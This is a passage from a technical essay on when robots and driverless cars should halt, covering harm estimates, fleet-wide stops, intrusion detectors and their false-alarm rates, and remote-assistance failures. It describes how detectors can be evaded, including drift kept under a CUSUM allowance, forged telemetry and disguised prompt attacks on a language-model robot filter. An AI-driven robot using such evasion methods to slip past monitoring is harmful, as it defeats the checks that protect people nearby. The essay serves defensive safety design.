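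Austin also shows that training can make a halt much less harmful. The car was in the wrong place, but somebody nearby knew how to move it. A halted robot that nobody can move is a bigger problem than one with a clearly marked brake release, even if both stopped for the same good reason.

### What decides how harmful a halt is

A halt can cause harm in two ways, through the act of stopping and through the time that the robot then stays there. As a rough estimate,

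expected harm = S + r × T

where S is the expected harm from stopping, r is the expected harm per hour while the robot stands still, and T is the number of hours until someone moves or restarts it.

Stability and load mostly determine S. A wheeled cart stops upright, so S is close to zero, while a humanoid in mid-stride may fall on someone. The load can matter as much as the robot, since a cart that brakes hard may spill something hot. The load can also affect r, since medicine that has to stay cold spoils if the cart's refrigeration depends on its battery.

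Location has the largest effect on r. A driver approaching a stopped car needs room to react and brake, which the formula for the delivery cart's stopping distance also gives. At 80 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the driver needs

22.2 × 1.5 + 22.2²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 + 41 = 74 m

to stop. On a straight road in daylight that's easy. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 60 m away, the driver is still doing about 47 km/h on impact. A car that can choose where to stop in its lane should therefore at least get past the bend and leave a clear view behind it.

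The rate also depends on who needs the robot or the space it occupies. Someone may be waiting for its cargo, or it may be blocking other robots. This part of the harm often comes suddenly. If the medicine in a hospital cart is due at 14:30, a halt from 14:00 to 14:25 may cause a little inconvenience, while one that lasts an hour longer could hurt a patient. Multiplying the rate by T is then misleading, and the designer should work with a deadline instead.

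These factors give very different results for different machines:

| Machine | Effect of stopping | Danger while it stays there | What limits the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in a fenced cell | Its brakes hold it | Very little, if nobody is inside | Lost production |
| Car on a fast road | Small if it brakes gently | Other drivers may hit it | The next vehicle behind |
| Drone in flight | It falls if the motors stop, but it can hover | Its battery drains | Minutes of charge |
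| Surgical robot | Its arms hold still inside the patient | Bleeding may continue | How soon the team can take over |

The traditional safety rules were written for the arm, and they're nearly right for it. The main exception is when the arm has trapped someone.

The surgical robot is the hardest of the four cases. The surgeon usually works from a console, controlling instruments that enter the patient through small cuts, and after a serious fault the arms typically lock in place. If an instrument is clamping a blood vessel, it should keep its grip, and cutting its power might release it. But if a vessel is bleeding elsewhere, the surgeon can't reach it with a locked robot, so the team has to take out the instruments by hand and continue without it. If the patient is losing 200 ml of blood a minute and the switch takes five minutes, the loss is a litre, roughly a fifth of an adult's blood.

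A surgical robot can still use a halt as its normal response to a fault because the trained team around it keeps T, the time until help arrives, short. A robotaxi stopped on a ring road at night may be in less immediate danger, but it may have to wait two hours for someone who can help.

A designer can reduce S by making the robot brake smoothly, and r by choosing where it stops. Reducing T mostly requires staff, and companies that want to run large fleets cheaply have a reason to employ as few people as possible.

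### When many machines stop together

When a whole fleet stops at once, T gets longer for most of its robots. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each takes 20 minutes to reach a stopped car and move it. A car that stops alone waits 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the crews clear ten every 20 minutes, so the last ten wait 200 minutes and the average wait is 110 minutes.

With the same traffic as in the Cruise example, a car standing in a lane has an expected 0.1 collisions an hour. The totals are then

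one car: 0.1 × 20/60 ≈ 0.03 collisions  
100 cars: 100 × 0.1 × 110/60 ≈ 18 collisions

so a hundred times as many cars cause about 550 times as many collisions. The second figure is probably too high, because traffic slows down once the road is blocked and most of the cars won't be on fast roads. But the total waiting time still grows roughly with the square of the number of cars, and each added car also makes it harder for the crews to get through. With ten crews, the company could obey Shanghai's 15-minute rule when one car breaks down, but 90 of the 100 cars would have no crew on the way by the deadline.

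An assessment that looks at one car at a time can miss the risk of many stopping at once. If cars broke down independently, each on one day in a thousand, a fleet of 1,000 would average one breakdown a day, and a hundred on the same evening would be practically impossible. But a server outage or a faulty software update affects every car at the same moment, and they all respond the same way. Each of the cars in Wuhan could have passed a test in which it alone lost its connection and stopped in a quiet lane.

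A company can lower this risk by dividing its fleet among servers that don't fail together and by installing updates on a few cars before the rest. It can also let a car that has lost only its network carry on to the next safe stopping place, so that the cars end up spread across side streets and car parks. Each car needs a list of nearby places and a rule for when one is full, because if every car headed for the same depot, they could cause a new jam at its gate.

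A suspected intrusion makes the choice harder, since an owner who thinks someone has taken over the whole fleet has good reason to stop every car immediately. If the intruder controls only the server, the cars can still drive themselves somewhere safe. If the driving software may be compromised, the intruder may control a hundred moving cars for as long as they stay on the road. The owner should still stop cars on quiet streets first if there is time, and warn the police before stopping any on a motorway.

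The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. The unexplained login gives every cart a reason to distrust the fleet server, because they all use it. Suppose 30 carts park by the nearest wall, each with a drawer of medicine, and three porters deliver the drawers by hand, taking 15 minutes for each. Only six drawers arrive within half an hour, and the last three arrive after two and a half hours. The porters therefore need a list of which drawers are urgent, on paper or on a computer that doesn't depend on the suspect server.

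### Battleshort

Armed forces use a setting called battleshort when a shutdown would do more harm than almost anything it could prevent. It bypasses some of a machine's protective features so that they can't interrupt a mission. The name comes from the practice of bridging, or "shorting", the fuses in electrical equipment before combat. On a warship, this could mean replacing the gun motors' fuses with solid copper bars. A motor might then overheat and burn out, but a ship that can't return fire may lose its whole crew.

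NASA used the same idea during the Apollo programme. Computers at a tracking station had a battleshort switch that bypassed the shutdowns for abnormal voltage, high temperature and failed cooling fans. Operators used it only for very short periods, such as when Apollo 8 entered lunar orbit, because shutting down a computer at that moment to prevent overheating would have protected the computer rather than the mission.

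Bypassing protection can also spread the damage. During the Naval Battle of Guadalcanal in November 1942, the US battleship South Dakota lost power to its radar and most of its guns, reportedly after an engineer locked a circuit breaker shut. A breaker cuts the power and also keeps a fault from spreading, so a crew that disables one may lose more equipment than it was trying to save.

Civilian robots sometimes need a mild form of this override. Cutting off a flying drone's battery at low voltage protects the battery but crashes the drone, so the motors should keep running until it has landed, even if this ruins the cells. A surgical robot with an overheating motor might need to run for another 30 seconds to withdraw an instrument. In both cases, the bypassed protection guards the equipment, and people are safer if the machine keeps running.

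An urgent delivery can justify overriding a protection for a hospital cart's own hardware, but not one that guards people. If a nurse could turn off the bumper switch, the cart might reach the patient sooner but run someone over on the way. The nurse could reasonably override a motor temperature warning for the last fifty metres, with the cart's braking check still running. The override should expire after a minute or two, be logged, and require a physical key on the cart. Without the key requirement, an intruder could switch on the override over the network and burn out the motors of every cart in the hospital.

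## False alarms, and attackers who trigger a halt on purpose

If the unexplained login in the cart's log turns out to be the technician's, the hospital has parked its carts and kept wards waiting for medicine for nothing. Whether robots should halt on suspicion therefore depends partly on how often the suspicion is right. When real intrusions are rare, most alarms are false even from a detector with a success rate above 95%, which developers often report. An attacker can also set off an alarm deliberately.

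### What detectors look for

Some detectors check who sent each of the robot's messages, when it was sent and whether its signature is valid. In the design by Martín and colleagues, a rule can react when a channel has more senders than it should, when messages arrive fast enough to suggest flooding, or when a message contains known malicious code.

Other checks compare sensors. For example, a drone can check its satellite position against what its camera sees. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) also describes a way to detect replayed video by calculating where the drone's shadow should fall at that place and time of day.

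A detector can also compare each reading with a prediction from a physical model, as the PX4 autopilot does. Small errors are easy to miss one at a time, so some detectors add them up. A common method, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + difference − allowance)

The detector measures the size of the gap between each reading and its prediction, subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

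Suppose a drone gets one satellite reading a second, and its detector has an allowance of 0.7 m and a limit of 5 m. A reading that is 6 m off triggers the alarm at once. Readings that stay 1.2 m off add 0.5 m a second to the detector's total and trigger the alarm after ten seconds. But if an attacker keeps the readings 0.7 m off, the total never rises. An autopilot that corrects its position by a fifth of each difference would then drift 0.14 m a second, or about 8 m a minute, without an alarm.

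*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes this weakness in drone detectors generally. The detectors respond well to sudden jumps but raise no alarm during a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its own state. Machine learning may help, but *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) notes that learned detectors need large datasets and perform poorly when sensors are noisy. With fixed limits, on the other hand, engineers have to recalibrate often as flying conditions change.

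Robots run by language models need a further check on whether an order or plan makes sense. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a filter for orders on a simulated wheeled robot. The filter immediately blocks any order that names two destinations, and sends other orders with suspicious phrases to a second language model to judge.

### How often detectors are wrong

Dorzhiev's filter raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but 58 of 570 disguised attacks (10.2%) got through. All 58 had passed the search for suspicious phrases, so the filter never sent them to the second model.

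Twenty commands are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly blocked 14% of harmless commands would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 20 through. The rule about two destinations would also block ordinary corrections, such as a nurse telling the cart to go to Ward B instead of Ward A.

Sabouri collects results for several other detectors:

| Detector | Reported result | False alarms | Tested on |
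|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for network traffic | 98.2% accuracy | 1.1% | General network traffic |
| RIDPS, for ROS 2 messages | 97.1% accuracy | 1.8% | General ROS 2 traffic |
| Shadow-Catcher, for false lidar obstacles | 91.2% of attacks caught | 17.5% | Automated cars |
| Check on the angles of lidar readings | 100% of attacks caught | 0.02% | Automated cars |

The tests used different data and different attacks, so the table doesn't show which detector is best. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is a particularly weak guide. If an intruder controls a robot on one day in 100,000, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

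Sabouri also warns that nobody has a dataset of attacks on four-legged robots, whose message patterns change with gait and terrain. These detectors will probably do worse on a walking robot than they do in the table.

Attacks by a capable attacker can also be much harder to detect than those in a standard test. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), researchers hijacked a robot while its operator's screen showed forged data of normal operation. They tried four checks on the forged data, including one for impossible speeds and one for positions that didn't match the velocities. Each check missed between 87% and 100% of the 100 attacks it was tried on. If the forged movement is complete and plausible, it may contain no contradiction for a check to find.

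### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that matches its published figures can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Axelsson (1999) explained this for office computers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and the argument applies equally to robots.

Suppose that one robot-day in 100,000 involves an intruder, where a robot-day is one robot working for one day. The detector catches 99% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other days. Over 100,000 robot-days, it produces

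true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1  
false alarms: 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. A hospital with 30 carts working every day would have about 11 false alarms a year and a real intrusion about once in nine years.

Axelsson's example was a site with a few dozen users whose computers logged a million events a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it raised one on every 1,000 harmless events, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

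A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless we know how often the detector makes a decision. At RIDPS's 1.8% rate, a cart that runs one check a minute would raise about nine false alarms in an eight-hour shift of 480 checks. To raise a false alarm in only one shift in 1,000, it would need a rate of about one in 480,000 checks.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. Suppose it catches 95% of intrusions, has a 1% false-alarm rate, and examines every alarm from the first detector. Over 100,000 robot-days, it confirms 0.94 true alarms and one false one, so

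0.94 / (0.94 + 1.00) ≈ 48%

of confirmed alarms are genuine.

The rate of one robot-day in 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 1,000, a single alarm would be right about half the time. The rate can also change suddenly. For example, after researchers published UniPwn, owners of affected Unitree robots had reason to take an alarm much more seriously than they had the week before.

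The hospital can use the same method to judge the login in the cart's log. Suppose technicians cause 20 unexplained logins a year and intruders cause one every nine years. The probability that an intruder made this login is then 1 in 181, or about 0.6%. Suppose also that the cart gets conflicting orders on 2% of ordinary trips and 40% of trips with an intruder in the system. The conflict between Ward A and Ward B is then 20 times as likely with an intruder as without one, which raises the probability of an intruder to about 10%.

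### When an alarm justifies a halt

A 10% chance of an intruder may or may not be a good reason to stop. Let p be the probability that the robot is compromised, h the harm from halting, and C the harm from carrying on under an intruder's control. Halting costs h whether or not there is an intruder, while carrying on has an expected cost of pC. The robot should therefore halt when

pC > h, or p > h/C

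This assumes that halting prevents all further harm from the intruder, and that carrying on does no harm if there is no intruder. If halting prevents only a share s of that harm, perhaps because the intruder can still use the camera, the threshold rises to h/(sC).

For a slow cart in a wide corridor, a halt usually means a short delay. If that delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a hijacked cart would do 1,000 units, the threshold for stopping is 0.1%. The cart should therefore stop at a single alarm, even though the alarm is right only 1% of the time.

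Halting is more dangerous for a car in the fast lane because other drivers may run into it. If halting there does 500 units of harm and a hijacked car would do 10,000, halting is justified only when the probability of a hijack is above 5%. A single alarm doesn't meet that threshold, but an alarm confirmed by the second check does.

The car can often wait for the second check before it decides. Suppose the check takes two seconds, in which a hijacked car would do 200 units of harm. The expected costs after the first alarm are

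halt at once: 500  
ignore the alarm: 0.0098 × 10,000 = 98  
wait, and halt if the second check agrees: 2.0 + 9.6 + 4.9 = 16.5

The three terms in the last line are the harm during the wait, the cost of the halts that follow, and the harm from intrusions the second check misses. Waiting would be a mistake for a machine that could do most of its damage in those two seconds, such as an arm holding a blade next to someone.

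All these costs are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Two reasonable designers could easily disagree about C by a factor of ten, which would change the threshold by the same factor. But the calculation helps explain why a machine-safety engineer and a robotaxi company can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same detector should trigger a halt.

### Graded responses

The robot also has choices between halting and carrying on as if nothing had happened. Suppose that at the first alarm a separate safety controller makes the car slow down and move away from the fast lane. This costs 20 units and prevents 40% of the harm from a hijacking. It is worth doing when

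p > 20 / (0.4 × 10,000) = 0.5%

and the car should go on to a full halt when the harm this would still prevent exceeds the extra cost:

p > (500 − 20) / (0.6 × 10,000) = 8%

The car slows down after a single alarm, at 1%, and stops after a confirmed one, at 48%. The option of slowing down raises the threshold for halting from 5% to 8%, because slowing down already prevents some of the harm.

The example from Martín and colleagues has four ranked alert levels: default, alert, compromised and halt. Normally, the robot can move to a stricter level by itself but needs a person's help to move back. Designers can mark a level as "soft", which lets the robot leave it without help once the problem seems to be over.

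In their trial, a Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm, drove between work areas. At the alert level, the robot turned off its camera, planned a route around a high-security zone and kept going. When they raised the level to compromised, it also shut down its laser sensor and its movement commands. After they lowered the level, the robot finished its trip. The trial only emulated the intrusion detector, so it supports the graded response but provides no evidence about false alarms.

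A mild response can make even a poor detector useful. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a robot that works out its position from camera images. The robot could travel at two speeds. Attackers interfered with 10% of the images at one speed and 70% at the other, and the safer speed changed along the route. The detector caught 75% of attacks but raised a false alarm on 25% of the untouched images.

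When alarms built up, the robot tried both speeds and kept the one with fewer alarms. This cut its average position error by about half. It worked because the detector would raise an alarm on about 60% of images at the more dangerous speed and 30% at the safer one, so counting alarms would soon show which speed was safer. But a needless change of speed does little harm, whereas a cart that halted for every false alarm at these rates would hardly move. Attacks in the simulation were also far more common than a hospital should expect.

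Another option is to replace the suspect part. *Chameleon* (2026) describes a system that swaps a suspect piece of the control software for a trained substitute that closely imitates it. After a false alarm, the machine becomes slightly less precise but can finish its job. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives the example of a drone that descends because of false satellite signals. The drone detects that its reported height doesn't fit its control actions, relies on a physical model's prediction instead, and climbs back to a safe height.

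These methods don't help if the detector misses the attack, since the substitute then never takes over. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a method that weighs uncertain alerts as evidence and probes further before recovery. The method did substantially better than existing ones, but only on a simulated cart balancing a pole.

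### Stopping a robot by making it suspicious

An attacker can easily disable a robot that halts on suspicion by pushing its estimate of p above h/C, without having to take control of it. The hospital cart would be especially easy to stop because its threshold is only 0.1%.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, demonstrated this on the Raven II, an experimental surgical robot that a surgeon operates over a network. Its software halted the whole system if a command would move an arm too fast or outside the permitted area. The researchers call this automatic halt a software emergency stop. A single forged command of this kind stopped the robot, and sending more kept anyone from restarting it, which would have made an operation impossible.

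Bonaci and colleagues concluded that the halt, which protected patients in ordinary use, could make them less safe during an attack. The immediate weakness was that the robot accepted commands from anyone on the network. In their tests, encrypting the data used about 3,000 kB of extra memory and did not noticeably increase processor use, so they recommended that every robot of this kind at least authenticate its commands.

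Authentication doesn't help when a real object triggers the halt. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protesters needed no computer skills, and the cars' sensors may have detected the cones correctly.

False sensor data can also make a robot halt. Dorzhiev fed a simulated robot distance readings that showed obstacles on almost every side but left the way ahead clear. The language model stopped the robot in all 30 runs. The filter for suspicious orders didn't help because it never examined the sensor data. An attacker with this much access could have sent motor commands directly, as Dorzhiev acknowledges, but a false obstacle is harder to investigate afterwards because the robot appears in the log to have stopped for a good reason.

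Repeated halts can keep a robot out of service. If someone needs 20 minutes to check and restart the hospital cart, an attacker who triggers a new alarm within a minute of each restart keeps it idle more than 95% of the time. Published false-alarm rates don't reflect this risk, because researchers measure them on harmless data.

One useful precaution is to distinguish an attempted intrusion from a successful one. If the cart receives a thousand orders with invalid signatures and rejects them all, somebody is trying to get in, but the rejections are not evidence that the orders it accepted are forged. The cart should report the bad orders and carry on. It should consider halting when there are signs that someone has got past a protection, such as a validly signed order that no authorised person remembers sending.

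### What the defences miss

Requiring several checks to agree makes a false alarm less likely and a deliberate one harder to cause, but it can also let more real attacks through. Suppose a robot has three independent checks, each of which catches 95% of intrusions and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

| The robot halts when | Intrusions caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any check raises an alarm | 99.99% | 3.0% |
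| At least two do | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

Halting the robot only when at least two of the three checks raise an alarm looks like a good compromise. An attacker then has to set off two checks to stop the robot, or evade two to go unnoticed.

These figures are far too optimistic if the checks share a sensor or a data source. The four checks in *Seeing is Not Believing* all examined the same forged data, so a fifth of the same kind would probably have helped little. Drones in a swarm can check their positions against one another, but if an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount, the distances between them still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot. To notice the shift, a swarm needs an outside reference, such as a landmark on the ground.

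A robot can also wait for weak evidence to build up. In simulations from *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), robots used many observations to decide whether to trust a communication link. With reasonably good detectors, no robot trusted a compromised link in any of 5,000 trials of 500,000 steps each.

The disadvantage is that this is slow. Suppose a check raises an alarm 60% of the time when there is an intruder and 40% of the time when there isn't. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an intruder by 1.5, and each quiet result divides them by 1.5. Starting from odds of one in 100,000, the robot needs about 28 more alarms than quiet results to reach even odds. That takes about 142 checks on average if there is an intruder. At one check a second, a cart moving at 1.5 m/s would travel more than 200 m in that time.

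Rate limits are another defence. Bonaci and colleagues proposed limiting how many commands a robot processes per second, so that a sudden burst can't make it jerk. A designer could also limit how often one source of alarms can halt the robot. After three halts in an hour, for instance, further alarms from that source would only slow the robot.

An attacker who knows about the limit could use it up with three harmless tricks and then begin the real intrusion. Repeated alarms should therefore trigger a different response rather than none. The cart could go to its charging station under its fallback controller and wait there for a technician without blocking a corridor. The limit should never apply to the emergency button or to the check that makes the cart brake for people.

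Graded responses have a similar weakness. If the robot only slows down at the first alarm, an attacker who stays just below the next threshold can continue the attack. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends that drones adjust their autonomy or their mission when they suspect false satellite signals, but notes that careful attackers can imitate natural drift and stay under the alarm limit. A robot should probably become stricter the longer it stays at a raised alert level, even if no single new sign would justify it.

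### Staff who stop responding

People also adapt to false alarms. In the hospital with 30 carts, staff would deal with about 100 false alarms over roughly nine years for each real one. Many staff would never have seen a real alarm, and it would be natural for them to assume the next one was false too.

Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. He noted that burglars have long known to defeat an electronic alarm during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. The University of Texas at Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* also warns that people disable or ignore a system with frequent false alarms. Neither source measured this in people who work with robots, but it seems very likely to apply to them.

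A detector is less effective when staff ignore its alarms. If it catches 99% of intrusions but staff investigate only half of its alarms, the hospital responds to about 50% of intrusions. Making the detector more sensitive could then lower that figure, because the extra false alarms would lead staff to investigate a smaller share of alarms. An attacker can encourage staff to ignore alarms by setting off harmless ones for a few weeks before the real attempt.

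Pilots face a similar problem. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) points out that false satellite signals can cause erroneous cockpit warnings, and that acting on those warnings can endanger the flight. But a pilot who learns to ignore such warnings may also ignore one about a real hazard.

The best remedy is to remove the harmless causes of alarms. Technicians account for most of the hospital's unexplained logins, so the hospital could have them register each update beforehand on a system that doesn't depend on the fleet server. If they registered 18 of their 20 logins a year, only two would remain unexplained. The chance that an unexplained login was an intruder's would then rise from 0.6% to about 5%, which would make the alarms worth investigating without any change to the detector.

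Technicians may also want to silence the login alarm while they work. This is reasonable if the alarm turns back on automatically, so the hospital could let them silence it for one cart and one hour at a time. An intruder could still log in to that cart during the hour, so the cart should stay parked, with its medicine drawer empty, until the technician has finished.

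## Whether the human can be reached and trusted, and who may restart the robot

If no registered update explains the login in the cart's log, someone has to investigate it. The cart's message to the pharmacist helps only if the person who replies does so in time, answers correctly and is who they claim to be. The original off-switch game assumes all three. Robotaxi companies have the most public experience in robotics of asking people for help, and it hasn't always gone well.

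### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. The company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm its choice before setting off. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

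*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports figures that city officials took from Waymo's data. The cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars were probably stuck in traffic.

The emergency services couldn't get through either. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's emergency department said dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). At a hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according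 to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

How much harm this did is unclear. In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but it did not say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). In a filing to the same regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, but acknowledged that its records were incomplete.

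Koopman, who had analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. William Riggs, an engineering professor, defended Waymo's performance and argued that giving the cars more freedom to act could have resolved the jams (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*). The 7,000 crossings support both views, since the cars could evidently drive through dark junctions. City officials were more worried about the next emergency, and the Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports concern that stalled cars might delay an evacuation after an earthquake.

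Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After December, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders.

If cars ask their assistants for help less often, they lose a human check when junctions are most confusing. This is probably still an improvement if the assistants nearly always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway, because asking then added delay and very little information. But Waymo has not published how often its assistants disagree with its cars.

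### Why the requests arrived together

A company can have plenty of assistants for an ordinary evening and far too few for a power cut. Suppose it has 800 cars on the road, each car asks for help once an hour, and an assistant needs 30 seconds to deal with each request. The work arriving each hour is

800 × 30 s = 24,000 s ≈ 6.7 hours

which keeps about seven assistants busy. A company with 20 on duty seems to have a comfortable margin. If the cars' requests were independent of one another, more than 20 cars would need help at the same time less than 0.001% of the time.

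Then the lights go out, and each car sends six requests an hour. Together the cars send 4,800 requests an hour, but 20 assistants can answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 40 requests a minute.

The backlog grows more slowly than that as cars queue, because a waiting car doesn't reach new junctions. If each car drives for ten minutes between one answer and its next question, the queue levels off with about 400 cars waiting for about ten minutes each. Half the fleet is then stopped in the road, even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

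These numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise with others. Requests caused by one shared event arrive together, so the average rate is a poor guide to how many assistants a company will need. A suspected intrusion is also a shared event. If all 30 hospital carts detect the same strange login and the pharmacist needs two minutes for each, the last cart waits an hour.

The hospital could group the questions so that a technician explains the login once for all 30 carts. This would save nearly an hour, but a false explanation would then affect every cart. The hospital could also deal with the most urgent drawers first, and have other people answer calls from staff who need a cart moved.

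Another approach is to limit the number of robots in service when the assistants are busy. The robotaxi company Zoox told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Reducing the number of cars works best before the streets are jammed, because a car leaving service still has to reach a parking place.

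### Who answers, and how quickly

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies about the people who assist their vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares the answers. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the calculation above with real figures.

Waymo's letter says that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most questions by itself before anyone replies. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle about 2.8 requests per car per hour. The real capacity for any one kind of request is lower, because assistants handle only the kinds they have trained for. If one centre fails, its work moves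 to another, but this doesn't help much when there are too few assistants.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. A US team with more training deals with collisions and the police. Markey's office criticises the overseas staffing, partly because the signal takes longer. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for overseas staff, compared with 150 within the United States. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

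A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters if the car has already stopped, but it matters more when an operator is driving. Tesla's operators can take over a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds.

A vehicle is safest when it doesn't need an answer from a human. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, work shifts of under eight hours and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Neither company published error rates, so it is unclear how much the difference matters.

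### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in which a remote assistant quickly gave a driverless car the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. A Waymo with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

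Nobody crashed. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the assistant wasn't the only one to make this mistake. But the car had acted correctly until the human assistant instructed it to do otherwise.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The licence is an unlikely explanation, since the assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection is also doubtful, because the car was standing still and the bus's arms were out the whole time it waited. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it issued its preliminary report.

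All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but his office argues that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this. The vehicles can probably reject some kinds of dangerous advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But when a car requests help because it can't reliably determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little to check the answer against.

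A better rule would account for the harm each mistake could cause. A wrong "yes" from the assistant leaves the car waiting behind a bus for another minute, while a wrong "no" may lead it to hit a child. The car could therefore accept a single "yes" but require a second assistant to confirm a "no".

Waymo had announced a software recall over school buses a month before the incident, but improving the driving software doesn't correct a mistake made by an assistant. The regulator was still looking into the problem in November, when it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

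### Few rules for remote assistants

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Markey has asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to take charge of it. California sets training requirements, which Zoox cites in its letter, and since July 2026 has required companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. The San Francisco dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes.

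The industry also has a 2023 best-practice document that allows assistants to give information or advice but not to drive. Waymo's letter says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against this document in 2025. The audit covered training and daily practice, but the published description gives no figure for assistants' wrong answers.

### When the person answering may be an impostor

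In Austin, a car drove past a school bus because an employee gave it a wrong answer. An impostor could have given the same answer on purpose, even without being able to steer the car.

A robot that suspects an intruder needs a person to tell it whether the network is safe, but its question and the answer both travel over that network. An intruder could block the question, answer it, or show the real operator a false picture of what the robot is doing. The operator can't be sure of the robot either, because hijacked software can send a convincing request for permission to do something harmful.

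Companies already protect these links quite heavily. Waymo and Tesla require a physical security device to log in, and Tesla's operators can connect only to a car that the company's software has assigned to them. May Mobility's vehicles reject expired commands, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval. These measures make it hard for an outsider to access these links, but they help less if the intruder controls the server that assigns the requests or has persuaded a real employee to help.

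The cart can include the chance of an impostor in its decision. With an operator who errs 10% of the time, asking was worth 4.6, and with an impostor who always gives the wrong answer it was worth −8. If q is the probability of an impostor, asking is worth

4.6(1 − q) − 8q = 4.6 − 12.6q

which is better than standing still as long as q is below about 37%. The strange login and the conflicting orders together suggested a 10% chance of an intruder. Even if that intruder could answer every question, asking would still be worth about 3.3.

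The result changes if a mistake does more damage. If the wrong delivery cost 200 instead of 20, asking even a genuine operator would be worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 200 = −2.6

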